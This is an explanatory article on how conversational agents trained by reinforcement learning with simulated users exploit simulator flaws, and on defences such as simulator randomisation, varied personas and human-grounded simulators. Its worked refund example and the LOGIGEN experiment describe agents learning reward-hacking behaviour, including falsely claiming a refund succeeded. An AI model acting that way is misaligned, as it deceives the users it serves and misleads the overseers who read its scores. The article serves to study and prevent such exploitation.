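# Defences against agents that exploit simulated users: varied, adversarial and human-grounded simulators

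## How an agent comes to exploit its simulated user

A conversational agent is a language model that carries out tasks through dialogue, such as answering a customer, booking a flight or editing a letter, and asks the user for any information it lacks. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This training requires many conversations, but people are slow and expensive, and few companies want to expose customers to a half-trained model. A second language model, which researchers call a user simulator, therefore usually plays the user. Most often it is a role-playing simulator, a general assistant model prompted to act as a user.

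The agent learns whatever behaviour scores well with the simulator, and some of that behaviour may fail with people. Simulator exploitation means gaining reward through behaviour that works only because the simulator differs from real users. Transfer failure is the broader term for losing some or all of the gain from training when the agent meets users it did not train with, especially real people.

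### The training loop

Each training conversation starts from a goal that the agent cannot see. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) takes goals, such as having a text rewritten concisely, from real chats with assistants and shows them only to the simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system that generates service tasks such as hotel bookings and order changes, gives the simulator a written task description and gives the agent the business rules and software tools for reading and changing a database.

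The simulator writes an opening message. The agent replies or calls a tool, the simulator answers, and they continue until the simulator emits a stop signal or the conversation reaches a limit. Suh and colleagues set the limit at five user turns. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) set it at sixteen turns in *UserRL*, a set of eight training environments with simulated users.

The agent then receives a reward. In Suh and colleagues' setup, two language-model judges are given the hidden goal and score the whole conversation from 0 to 10. *LOGIGEN* compares the final database with the correct one and counts a success only if they match.

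The last step changes the agent. All three projects use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Qian and colleagues run eight conversations per task. In the standard form of the method, conversation i with reward R_i receives the advantage

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the replies in that conversation more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. The result is a new policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its replies, and the loop starts again. People have no part in any of this, unless someone has built knowledge of them into the simulator or the reward.

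### The user is the agent's world

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever determines what happens after the agent acts, such as physics for a robot. A conversational agent's environment is mostly the user. Suh and colleagues formally treat the user as the environment's transition function, which gives the probabilities of what the agent sees next, given the conversation so far and the agent's reply.

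An agent trained with a simulated user also learns the simulator's errors about how users behave. If simulated customers always know their order numbers, the agent gets no training with customers who don't. Role-playing simulators also tend to be predictable and respond in much the same way each time to the same reply, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. An agent can become very good at the narrow set of conversations such a simulator produces and still have little practice with other kinds.

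That is one cause of transfer failure: situations the simulator never produces. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, isolate it neatly. They train an agent with a simulated user who states every detail, then test it with the same simulator after replacing each sentence of the user's replies, with probability 0.4, by a marker for inaudible speech. The task and the user's knowledge stay the same. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the success of their 4-billion-parameter agent falls from 53.9% to 41.2%, a loss of 12.7 points. Nothing in this experiment tempted the agent into bad behaviour. It had simply never met a half-heard customer. (Training on the masked replies with standard GRPO did not reliably help either.)

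The other cause is false reward, where training steers the agent towards the simulator's errors. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the typical case, a simulator that agrees with the agent's mistakes, so that the agent learns to optimise for the simulator's approval instead of success at the task. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) described the problem earlier in robotics. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, they call it simulation optimisation bias and show that it can occur without any systematic flaw in the simulator. Suppose ten policies are equally good in reality and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount that averages zero. The policy with the best simulated score will be the one with the error that raises its score most, so the score overstates how well the policy works in reality. The problem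 is probably worse when a language model plays the user, because its errors consistently make it too helpful and agreeable, and so do not average out.

The two causes call for different responses, because further training on the same simulator mostly wastes effort when a situation is missing but makes the agent worse when there is a false reward.

### What training maximises, and what it should

Let J_S(π) be the average reward that policy π earns in conversations with simulator S, and J_H(π) the average reward it earns with people. Training raises J_S, but developers want a high J_H. The gap between them is J_S(π) − J_H(π).

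*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) uses another definition, which compares the trained policy's value in the real world with the best value any policy could reach there. This definition is cleaner in theory, but nobody knows the best achievable score with human customers.

A small example shows how the two objectives come apart. Take a simulator with one flaw: it accepts any confident statement that the refund has gone through. The agent has two possible replies. An honest one, which reports what it could and could not do, earns 0.6 with everyone. The exploit, a confident claim of success, earns 1.0 with the flawed simulator and 0.2 with people, who check their bank accounts, and also 0.2 with any simulator that lacks the flaw. If the agent uses the exploit with probability p, then

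J_S = 0.6 + 0.4p  and  J_H = 0.6 − 0.4p.

Every increase in p helps by the first measure and hurts by exactly as much by the second.

If seven of the eight attempts in one update are honest and one happens to be the exploit, the average reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.13. The exploit then gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest reply about −0.4, so the update makes the exploit more likely and honest replies less likely. The exploit probably turns up more often in the next group, and its reward is still above the average, as it is for every p below 1. Training settles at p = 1, where the agent earns 1.0 in simulation and 0.2 with people.

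An update can reinforce an exploit only if the exploit appears at least once. This is weak protection, because a reply with a probability of 1% will turn up in about 8% of groups of eight replies, and a training run contains many groups.

The level of J_H alone does not reveal how much of the training was worth having, because some users are just harder to serve. A better measure is the share of gain carried over, the agent's improvement with new users divided by its improvement with the training simulator:

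share = [J_H(after) − J_H(before)] / [J_S(after) − J_S(before)]

A share of 1 means that the whole gain survives, 0 that none does, and a negative value that training made the agent worse for the people it was meant to serve. In the refund example the share is −1 from any starting point. (With an unseen simulator in place of people, the same formula gives the share carried over to that simulator.)

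Training against a simulated user can lower an agent's score with real people. In an early case, *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to haggle over books, hats and balls against a fixed model that had learned to imitate human negotiators. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score with that model from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its score with people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, so the share of the simulated gain that carried over to people was about −0.24. This is probably because hard bargaining worked on the simulated partner but made people walk away more often. According to the paper, models that only imitate people were too willing to compromise. Agreement with humans fell from 76.5% to 67.3%, and a failed deal scores zero. Among the deals that people did accept, the agent's score rose slightly.

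In the masking experiment, Bao and colleagues' agent scored 46.7% with clear users and 32.0% with masked ones before training. Training with clear users added 7.2 points with clear users and 9.2 with masked ones, so the measure is above 1. For the same model on ToolWOZ, a second set of booking tasks, it is about 0.7. These ratios are rough, since three runs of one ToolWOZ configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. Still, the 12.7-point drop mostly reflects how hard masked users are for any agent, trained or not, rather than lost training gains.

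A simulator can also understate how well an agent will do with people. When Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated user with people in two guessing games, their trained 4-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 in one and from 0.61 to 0.78 in the other. The simulator had answered with little more than yes, no or maybe, while people added hints. They tested only trained agents with people, so it is unknown how much training improved the agents' scores with them.

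### How simulators differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers the most extensive comparison of simulated users with people, and so a measure of the errors an agent could exploit. The study used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests with access to a database, and replaced the simulated customer with 451 crowd workers in the United States. They role-played the customers in all 165 tasks, with three independent groups each covering every task. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so any difference in outcome comes from the user.

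People disclosed less at a time than GPT-4o did. In a typical retail exchange, the human customer typed only a name and postcode, got an error, tried a user ID, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, supplied everything in full sentences and finished in three. Turns of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of human turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Politeness markers appeared in 15.3% of human turns and 49.0% of GPT-4o's.

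The simulators' clarification behaviour differed from people's in both directions. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned (further trained) on what real users wrote, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of its turns and used markers of certainty about ten times as often as people did.

When something went wrong, people bluntly repeated themselves or complained, while the simulators more often changed the subject politely. GPT-4o switched to an alternative request in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. This measure is loose because the word-matching covers all turns, not just those after an agent's error.

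Language models also rated the conversations differently from people, who filled in a survey after each one. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%, but judged task completion slightly more harshly.

The differences between simulated and human users affect the agent's results. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Its success rate was lower with the four specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. On their 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. Prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show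 frustration brought some of its habits closer to human ones but pushed others past the human level, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with American participants. On the hardest tasks, its success rate rose from 0% in simulation to 30.8% with these participants, though a rate of 0% could not have fallen. On the full retail set, changing only the simulator raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

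None of these agents had trained against these simulators, so the figures measure how wrong the simulators are, not how far an agent would exploit them. A uniform error might do little harm, because if a simulator added the same bonus to every conversation, GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group average. The harm comes from errors that favour one reply over another, and several of the errors above look capable of doing so. A simulated customer who volunteers everything gives the agent no reason to learn to ask, and one who moves on politely after a mistake gives it little reason to avoid mistakes.

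The reward can also be wrong even if the simulated user is perfect, and better simulators will not fix that. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures had succeeded.

Researchers disagree about what to change. Some want more varied simulated users, because an exploit that works on one version of the user will fail on enough others that it no longer increases the agent's reward. Others want harder users, including simulators trained or selected by search to make agents fail. A third group wants more realistic users. A trial with 283 people by Suh and colleagues supports this view, as does *MIMESIS* (2026), which trained its simulator partly on human conversations. Agents trained with that simulator beat those trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine simulators kept out of training. A fourth group thinks no simulator will be good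 enough alone, and that the training itself has to include real conversations.

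## The argument from robotics for randomising the simulator

The idea of protecting an agent by varying its simulator is most developed in robotics, where engineers met the same problem earlier. A robot that learns by trial and error may need millions of attempts, so it often learns in a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. Every such program gets some of the physics wrong. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, credits Koos and colleagues with the term "reality gap" and with the 2010 hypothesis that the best solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator models badly.

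Domain randomisation is an alternative to building a more accurate simulator. It keeps the simulator crude and changes its settings at random throughout training. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) hoped that, with enough variability in simulation, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a table is can usually give a range that contains the true value. A policy that works at every value in that range also works at the true one, so nobody has to measure it. A trick that depends on one wrong friction value fails at most of the others, so the agent no longer benefits from using it.

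### One objective, many simulators

Write ξ for the simulator's settings, such as masses and friction, and J_ξ(π) for the average reward that policy π earns under those settings. Ordinary training fixes ξ at the engineer's best guess. Domain randomisation draws ξ from a probability distribution ν, which the engineer chooses, and maximises the average over the draws:

J_DR(π) = E_{ξ∼ν} [ J_ξ(π) ]

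(Worst-case training, in which an adversary picks the settings, is a different method.)

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used this objective to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Each training round started with a random target and random values for 95 settings. These included the puck's mass (0.1 to 0.4 kg, where the real puck weighed about 0.2 kg), its friction (0.1 to 5) and the damping of each joint (0.2 to 20 times its default value). Most settings stayed fixed for one attempt of 100 actions, while the sensor noise and the delay between actions varied from step to step.

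The arm then attempts the task. It receives a reward of 0 for each step at which the puck is at the target and −1 for every other step. Since early attempts nearly all fail, the program often relabels a stored attempt as if the target had been a place the puck did reach, so that the failed attempt becomes a usable example. The program then updates two networks, the policy and a network that estimates future reward. The policy receives only what the robot could observe. The second network also receives the randomised settings and is not used after training. The next round uses a new target and new settings. Training used about 100 million samples and took eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

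The averaged objective can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In the refund example, suppose only a fraction q of the simulated customers are gullible and accept the false claim. The claim then earns 0.2 + 0.8q on average, which exceeds the 0.6 for honesty only when q is above one half. Randomisation therefore only has to make the flaw rare enough, not remove it, provided the agent cannot tell the gullible customers from the rest. Varying the customers' names, moods and errands does not help if they are all still gullible.

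### With and without randomisation on real robots

Tobin and colleagues worked on perception, not reinforcement learning. They trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. The training images were crude computer renderings in which every surface had a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern, up to ten irrelevant objects were added, and the positions of the lights and camera varied. On 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, the networks' average error was about 1.5 cm, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

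They trained detectors with parts of the randomisation removed, but never with all of it removed, so its total benefit is unknown. Accuracy fell markedly when training used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving the irrelevant objects out of training raised the error from 1.8 to 7.2 cm in real scenes that contained such objects, but made almost no difference when the target stood alone.

Peng and colleagues provide the direct comparison for a learned policy. They tested every version in simulation under randomised settings and then on the real arm:

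| Training of the pushing policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |
| Randomisation, no memory | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Randomisation, last eight states and actions as input | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Randomisation, learned memory | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |

The first two rows differ only in randomisation, and the first policy succeeded in none of its ten trials while the second succeeded in eight of twelve. If an untrained arm almost never succeeds, the share of gain carried over is close to 1 for the last row's policy and 0 for the first row's. The benefit of memory is less certain, because with so few trials, the gap between 0.67 and 0.89 could partly be luck.

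Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) report an even starker contrast in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They trained the hand's vision system with and without randomised images. Without randomisation, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4.0 degrees in simulation and by 128.8 degrees on real images, about what random guessing would give. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. A developer without real images could have compared the two systems only in simulation, where the randomised one was worse.

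### Why a few simulators are not enough

No training run averages over every possible setting. It uses some number n of sampled simulators and maximises

Ĵ_n(π) = (1/n) Σ J_{ξ_i}(π)

The winning score is therefore subject to simulation optimisation bias, which Muratore and colleagues write as

b_n = E[ max_π Ĵ_n(π) ] − max_π E[ J_ξ(π) ] ≥ 0

The first term is the best score on the sample, averaged over possible samples. The second is the best score any single policy could achieve over the whole distribution. The bias cannot be negative, because the optimiser picks its policy after the sample is fixed.

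They also prove that the expected bias never grows as simulators are added. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of its average scores on the n + 1 subsets that each leave one simulator out. A single policy chosen for all n + 1 simulators cannot do better across those subsets, on average, than policies chosen separately for each. The expected best score on a sample therefore falls or stays level as the sample grows, while the true optimum does not change.

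In the refund example, suppose 30% of all possible simulated customers are gullible, so that honesty is the best policy over the whole distribution. An agent that trains with one customer has a 30% chance of drawing a gullible one and learning to lie. With three customers, it learns to lie if at least two are gullible, which happens 22% of the time. The chance falls to 16% with five customers and to under 3% with 21. The bias falls from 0.12 with one customer to 0.036 with three and 0.018 with five.

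Muratore and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. Their algorithm trains a candidate policy, trains rival policies on fresh sets of simulators, and measures how far the candidate falls short of each rival on the rival's own set. It repeats the process with more simulators until an upper estimate of the shortfall drops below a chosen threshold. The guarantee is approximate and covers only new simulators from the same distribution. If every customer in the distribution is gullible, b_n is exactly zero for any n, and the stopping rule is satisfied even though the agent lies to everyone.

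### When theory limits the loss, and why memory matters

A guarantee about real-world performance needs an assumption that links the simulator to the real world. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds and assume that the real world is one of them, without knowing which. They measure the gap by comparing a policy's real-world reward with the best reward achievable there, not with its score in simulation.

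They suppose that there are M worlds and that some policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most C in every one. Domain randomisation returns the policy with the best average reward, so that policy's shortfalls across the M worlds total at most MC. Even if the entire shortfall occurs in the real world, the gap there is at most MC.

The agent must then find a policy that does well in every world. This generally requires memory, so that the policy can use its first steps to identify which world it is in and act accordingly. Suppose a cart's steering may be wired either way round. A fixed rule that corrects a leftward drift under one wiring makes it worse under the other, but a rule that remembers the effect of its last correction can switch direction if the drift grew.

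For a task of H steps, Chen and colleagues show that the gap grows no faster than

D √( M³ H log(MH) )

where D limits how many steps the agent needs, on average, to get from any situation to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks as the task gets longer. If every pair of worlds differs clearly somewhere, the gap grows even more slowly, with the cube of log H. Without memory a policy may, in the worst case, go on losing a fixed amount at every step.

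Theorists are still working out how much memory a policy needs. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026), a control theory paper on linear systems, describes collections of systems that no single fixed linear rule can stabilise using only the current state, but that a simple rule can stabilise if it also uses recent history. In robotics, Akkaya and colleagues found signs that the policy controlling their simulated hand used its memory to adapt. Its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around four seconds, and erasing its memory partway through slowed it down again.

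These guarantees carry over poorly to conversations. With only three simulated users, a conversation of 16 turns and D at its minimum of 1, the formula gives a bound of about 41 (ignoring an unknown constant). An agent that can earn at most 1 per turn cannot lose more than 16 anyway, so the bound is uninformative at that length. The theorem also requires that the agent can always recover from a bad situation. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the task, which is the worst possible rate. A robot arm can meet the condition by returning to its starting position, but an agent cannot recover a customer who has hung up. If it has to experiment to find out whom it is talking to, it may lose the customer.

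### The price of a wide range

Making every range enormous has a drawback, because a policy that must work across all the simulator's settings, without information about which one applies, has to compromise. Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who wants to be thrown as low as possible and must adjust the spring without knowing which planet it is. The best adjustment lies between the ideals for the two planets and is right for neither. Similarly, a driver who cannot tell whether a road is icy drives slowly on dry roads too. Roboticists worry that wide ranges produce overly cautious policies like this. Memory reduces the problem only where the policy can easily identify its situation.

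Widening the ranges of the simulator's settings also weakens the theoretical bound. When the settings vary continuously, the bound of Chen and colleagues requires that similar simulators give similar results near the real world, and it divides by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality, which a wider range usually lowers. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* adds that with many parameters this probability is exponentially small under uniform randomisation, so engineers need strong prior knowledge to choose the distribution. With 95 independent settings, if "close" meant only landing in the correct half of each range, about one draw in 4 × 10²⁸ would qualify. Peng and colleagues' arm still worked, so the bound is evidently far too pessimistic for pushing a puck, probably because many of the settings hardly affect which action is best.

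Akkaya and colleagues found a more practical drawback. When they trained policies from scratch in simulation to turn a block in the robot hand, with randomisation fixed at four different widths, training took longer at wider ranges. They suspect that beyond some width a hard task becomes unlearnable, because the policy succeeds too rarely to get a useful signal. This experiment was only in simulation, and it shows that wide randomisation slows learning rather than that it makes policies timid.

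Automatic domain randomisation widens the range of simulator settings as the policy improves. It starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand, so each setting's lower and upper limits are initially the same. From time to time the program fixes one setting at one of its limits, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that limit, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if their average is above a high threshold, and back in if the average is below a low one. All other training uses random draws from within the current limits. The policy therefore always practises on a range it can nearly handle, and nobody has to guess in advance how wide the range should be.

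They compared automatic ranges with hand-set ones on the real hand, training both policies for just under 14 days with the same computing power. The score was the number of consecutive block rotations, up to 50. In simulation, the policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better, scoring 42.5 against 40.5. On the robot, it scored 2.7, while the policy with automatic ranges scored 13.3. By the project's own measure of width, the automatic ranges had become at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set ones, on geometric average. A much longer and larger run with automatic ranges scored 32.0 on the robot.

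The famous Rubik's Cube result needs more careful interpretation. In a like-for-like comparison after two weeks of training, automatic randomisation ranges raised the average number of successful moves from 1.8 to 3.8, out of the 43 that a full scramble requires. The higher average of 26.8 came from a policy that trained for months with more computing power, while the team also improved the simulator and the network. That policy completed the full sequence in two of ten trials. Neither comparison includes a control policy trained without randomisation.

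The same project also shows how hand-set ranges become outdated. A policy from OpenAI's earlier work had averaged 18.8 rotations of the block. When Akkaya and colleagues ran it again on their updated robot, it achieved 4.0, presumably because the hardware and simulation had changed. Another way to keep a range current is to refit it to real data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes earlier work that repeatedly adjusted the distribution of simulators until the policy behaved similarly in simulation and reality. Refitting the range for a conversational agent would require conversations with real people.

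### Friction has a range, but what is the range of a person?

All of these methods start from a list of settings to vary. An engineer can weigh a puck and change its mass in a physics engine without changing anything else about it. Nobody has a comparable list for a person. Developers could start with the differences that Zhou and colleagues measured, but those cover only the habits someone thought to count. Prompting is also an unreliable way to adjust these habits, because Zhou and colleagues found that asking a simulator for more human habits made it less like people overall. Automatic widening doesn't supply the missing settings, since it only extends the ranges of settings that somebody has already defined.

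Leaving out one kind of variation can greatly reduce performance, even in robotics. Peng and colleagues repeated their training with one kind of variation switched off at a time. Real-world success fell from 0.89 to 0.64 with fixed masses for the arm's parts, to 0.48 with fixed puck friction, to 0.29 with a fixed delay between actions and to 0.25 without sensor noise. The remaining variation did not make up for the loss. With simulated customers, the missing variation might be in whether they check their bank accounts. A thousand personas of different ages and tempers would not help if they all believed the agent without checking.

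Defenders of the analogy can fairly reply that the real world lay outside the simulated range in robotics too. Tobin and colleagues list bending parts, slack gears and wear among the effects that physics engines of the time left out, and none of their simulated tables looked like a real one. When Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which no simulation had included, the arm still succeeded in 91% of trials. Akkaya and colleagues found that their robot hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together, though they didn't measure how often it succeeded.

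So reality need not be one of the training worlds, although Chen and colleagues assume that it is. The behaviour that works across those worlds only has to work in the real one too. A detector that sees thousands of textures, none of which affects the right answer, learns to ignore texture, including wood grain. An agent that trains with terse, rambling and rude customers may likewise learn to ignore style. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the hope that real people will look like one more variation. But such training gives no protection against an error that all the simulated users share.

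Robotics has errors of that kind too, and randomisation did not fix them. In OpenAI's original simulation of the hand, the two end joints of each finger moved by about the same amount. In the real hand, as in a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends first. Akkaya and colleagues found the error by sending the same commands to both hands and comparing their movements. They then rebuilt that part of the model with an extra tendon and pulleys and recalibrated it, which improved performance significantly. A developer cannot run the same check on a customer, because a customer will not have the same conversation twice. The agreeableness of a role-playing simulator is probably more like the wrongly built finger than an uncertain friction value, because it comes from the underlying model's training as a helpful assistant. A new persona in the prompt may therefore leave it in place.

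## Varying the personas and behaviour of one simulator

The easiest way to randomise a simulated user is to keep one language model and change how it plays the part. A developer can raise the model's sampling temperature, describe a different person in each prompt, or tell the model how to behave. None of these methods requires a second model or further training.

### What each setting changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and the program picks one at random with probability

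p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. A temperature of 0.1 raises each of them to the tenth power and rescales the results, so a choice of 60% against 40% becomes one of 98% against 2%. A simulated user at low temperature therefore gives nearly the same answer every time, and an agent can learn to count on it.

A low temperature exaggerates whatever the model does most often, which is harmful where the model's usual reply is wrong. Suppose the simulated customer in the refund example accepts the false claim 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, and that the choice depends on a single token. At a temperature of 0.1, it accepts the claim 98% of the time. Lying then earns 0.99 on average, compared with 0.68 at a temperature of 1. Honesty earns 0.6, so the higher temperature reduces the advantage of lying but doesn't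 remove it. If the customer accepted the claim only 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would make the customer almost impossible to fool.

Temperature acts afresh on every token, but a persona lasts for the whole conversation. If the developer uses persona k with probability w_k, the probability of a whole conversation c with a given agent is

P(c) = Σ_k w_k P(c | k)

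A persona can therefore produce a customer who is evasive from start to finish, which random wording rarely does.

A persona description such as "an annoyed retired teacher" doesn't specify what the simulated user would type, so it may change only the tone of the messages. A behaviour instruction, such as to answer one question at a time, changes what information the agent gets at each turn and therefore what it has to do next.

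### Training with a predictable user

*LOGIGEN* provides the clearest evidence on temperature, in an experiment on what it calls user simulator hacking. The team trained two copies of a Qwen 32B model by reinforcement learning on some of their service tasks, without the initial imitation training that their main agents received. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both runs, at a temperature of 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other. During training, the team tested both agents on τ²-bench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user and then with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

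The agent trained with the low-temperature user earned more reward in training, and sooner. Its test scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high throughout, but its retail score with GPT-4.1 peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the high-temperature user earned less in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first agent. Choosing between them by training reward alone would therefore have favoured the agent that ended up worse with GPT-4.1.

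The fall matters more than the gap, because an agent that merely lacked practice with other users would be expected to level off, while a false reward would make it get worse as training continues. The agent could not have raised its reward through flattery, since the reward depends on the final state of a database. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate any such phrasing, and the agent may instead have lost the ability to handle wording it no longer encountered.

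No people took part, and GPT-4.1 is another helpful assistant model that probably shares many of DeepSeek-V3.2's habits. The results are plotted as curves without a table of scores, so readers can't calculate how much of the gain carried over. In the project's headline result, its best agent succeeds in 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7% before training. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing, so this result doesn't show whether the gain carries over to other users.

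Changing the temperature adds only limited variety. If a model always volunteers its order number, a higher temperature mostly makes it do so in more ways. *LOGIGEN* calls temperature variation an initial step and recommends adding personas, interruptions and different underlying models.

### Searching for personas that behave like people

Persona Policies, a method from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), automates the writing of personas and checks how the resulting users behave. It searches over versions of a short Python program that contains prompts and a list of behaviours, initially terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. For each task, a language model generates up to ten personas at once, with each behaviour switched on or off, and then expands each persona into a paragraph or two of instructions. The program adds these instructions to the simulator's normal prompt,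 with a notice that they affect how the customer communicates but not what the customer wants.

The simulator plays each persona with a fixed agent, and the program reduces the customer's side of every conversation to 19 numbers. These include words per turn, the rate of polite phrases, the share of identifying details in the first message and how often the customer rejects a statement. Two scores follow. Human-likeness is the probability of "human" from a classifier that learned to separate the default simulator from real people, using the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected. Coverage measures how well the personas for a task spread over the range of human behaviour:

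coverage = 1 − min(1, err / 2d)

Here err is the sum of two averages: the distance from each human conversation to the nearest simulated one, and the distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest human one. The scale d is the average distance between two human conversations. The first average stays large if the simulator produces ten copies of one realistic customer, and the second if it produces ten bizarre customers.

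A language model then edits the program, using the scores and another model's critique of the program's best and worst conversations. The search runs for up to 70 rounds and keeps the best program in each band of human-likeness and coverage. Successful programs replaced the vague starting traits with concrete habits, such as sending thoughts in fragments, giving one piece of information per message or answering only the last thing the agent asked.

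On retail tasks, with a Qwen model as the user, the scores were:

| User | Human-likeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Ten personas from a single prompt | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Persona program before the search | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Persona program after the search | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| People | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The last two coverage figures look closer than they are, because the human figure uses groups of three people per task and the persona figure uses groups of ten. Still, in a blind test, 16 annotators judged the persona-driven customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the default simulator.

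The method relies on an instruction to keep the task unchanged, but the generated personas sometimes change it. In one sample task, a customer wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zip and also to change his address. One persona's instructions include "forgetting" the half zip, and another's include forgetting the address. If the customer never mentions a requirement, no agent can satisfy it. This matters particularly for GRPO, because if each attempt at a task had a different persona, an update could reinforce replies just because the customer was easier.

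### How much the personas improved the agent

The training experiment in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example conversations, rather than reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 4 31B on successful conversations with the default simulator and another on a mixture of those and successful conversations with personas. Both copies received the same amount of data and number of updates. Because neither agent searched for whatever earned reward, the experiment tests robustness to unfamiliar users but not resistance to exploitation.

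The team then tested both agents with four deliberately difficult simulated customers from other research. In retail, average success was 18.1% before training, 21.3% after training with the default simulator and 25.0% after training with the mixture. With 40 tasks per customer, the mixture's advantage over the default simulator was six more successes in 160 conversations, five of them with the customer who keeps second-guessing earlier turns. Results with the incoherent and impatient customers did not change. In tests with the default simulator, training with the mixture raised success from 67.5% to 75.0%, so the added variety did no visible harm there. Pooled over retail and airline tasks, the gain with difficult customers was smaller, from 31.7% to 34.1%.

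The team also ran a live study in which 36 people completed 239 chats without knowing which agent they had. The agent trained on default conversations succeeded in 29.5% of chats, and the agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4%. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a relative increase, "+23%". If the chats were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points either way, so the raw difference could be due to chance. Comparing the agents within each task gives a stronger result, with about twice the odds of success for the agent trained on the mixture. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% of chats to 10.2%.

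These results are encouraging because few persona methods have been tested with people. But participants received suggestion cards as they chatted, and every set offered one cooperative move and one resistant move, such as withholding a detail. The cards therefore encouraged some of the same friction that the second agent had practised on. The study also did not include the untrained agent, so it is unknown how much of the gain from training carried over to people.

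### The habits that personas leave in place

The main objection to varying a simulator's personas and behaviour is that the same model plays every persona, however many there are, and its training shapes how it plays each one.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, show how differently models interpret the same script. They ran τ-bench with six different models as the customer and GPT-4.1 as the agent. Some of the benchmark's scripts include instructions about the customer's emotions. Given the instruction "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. With such instructions, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters and its rate of frustration words was 16.7%, compared with 514 characters and 2.1% without them. GPT-4o's rate of frustration words barely changed, from 0.9%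 to 1.2%.

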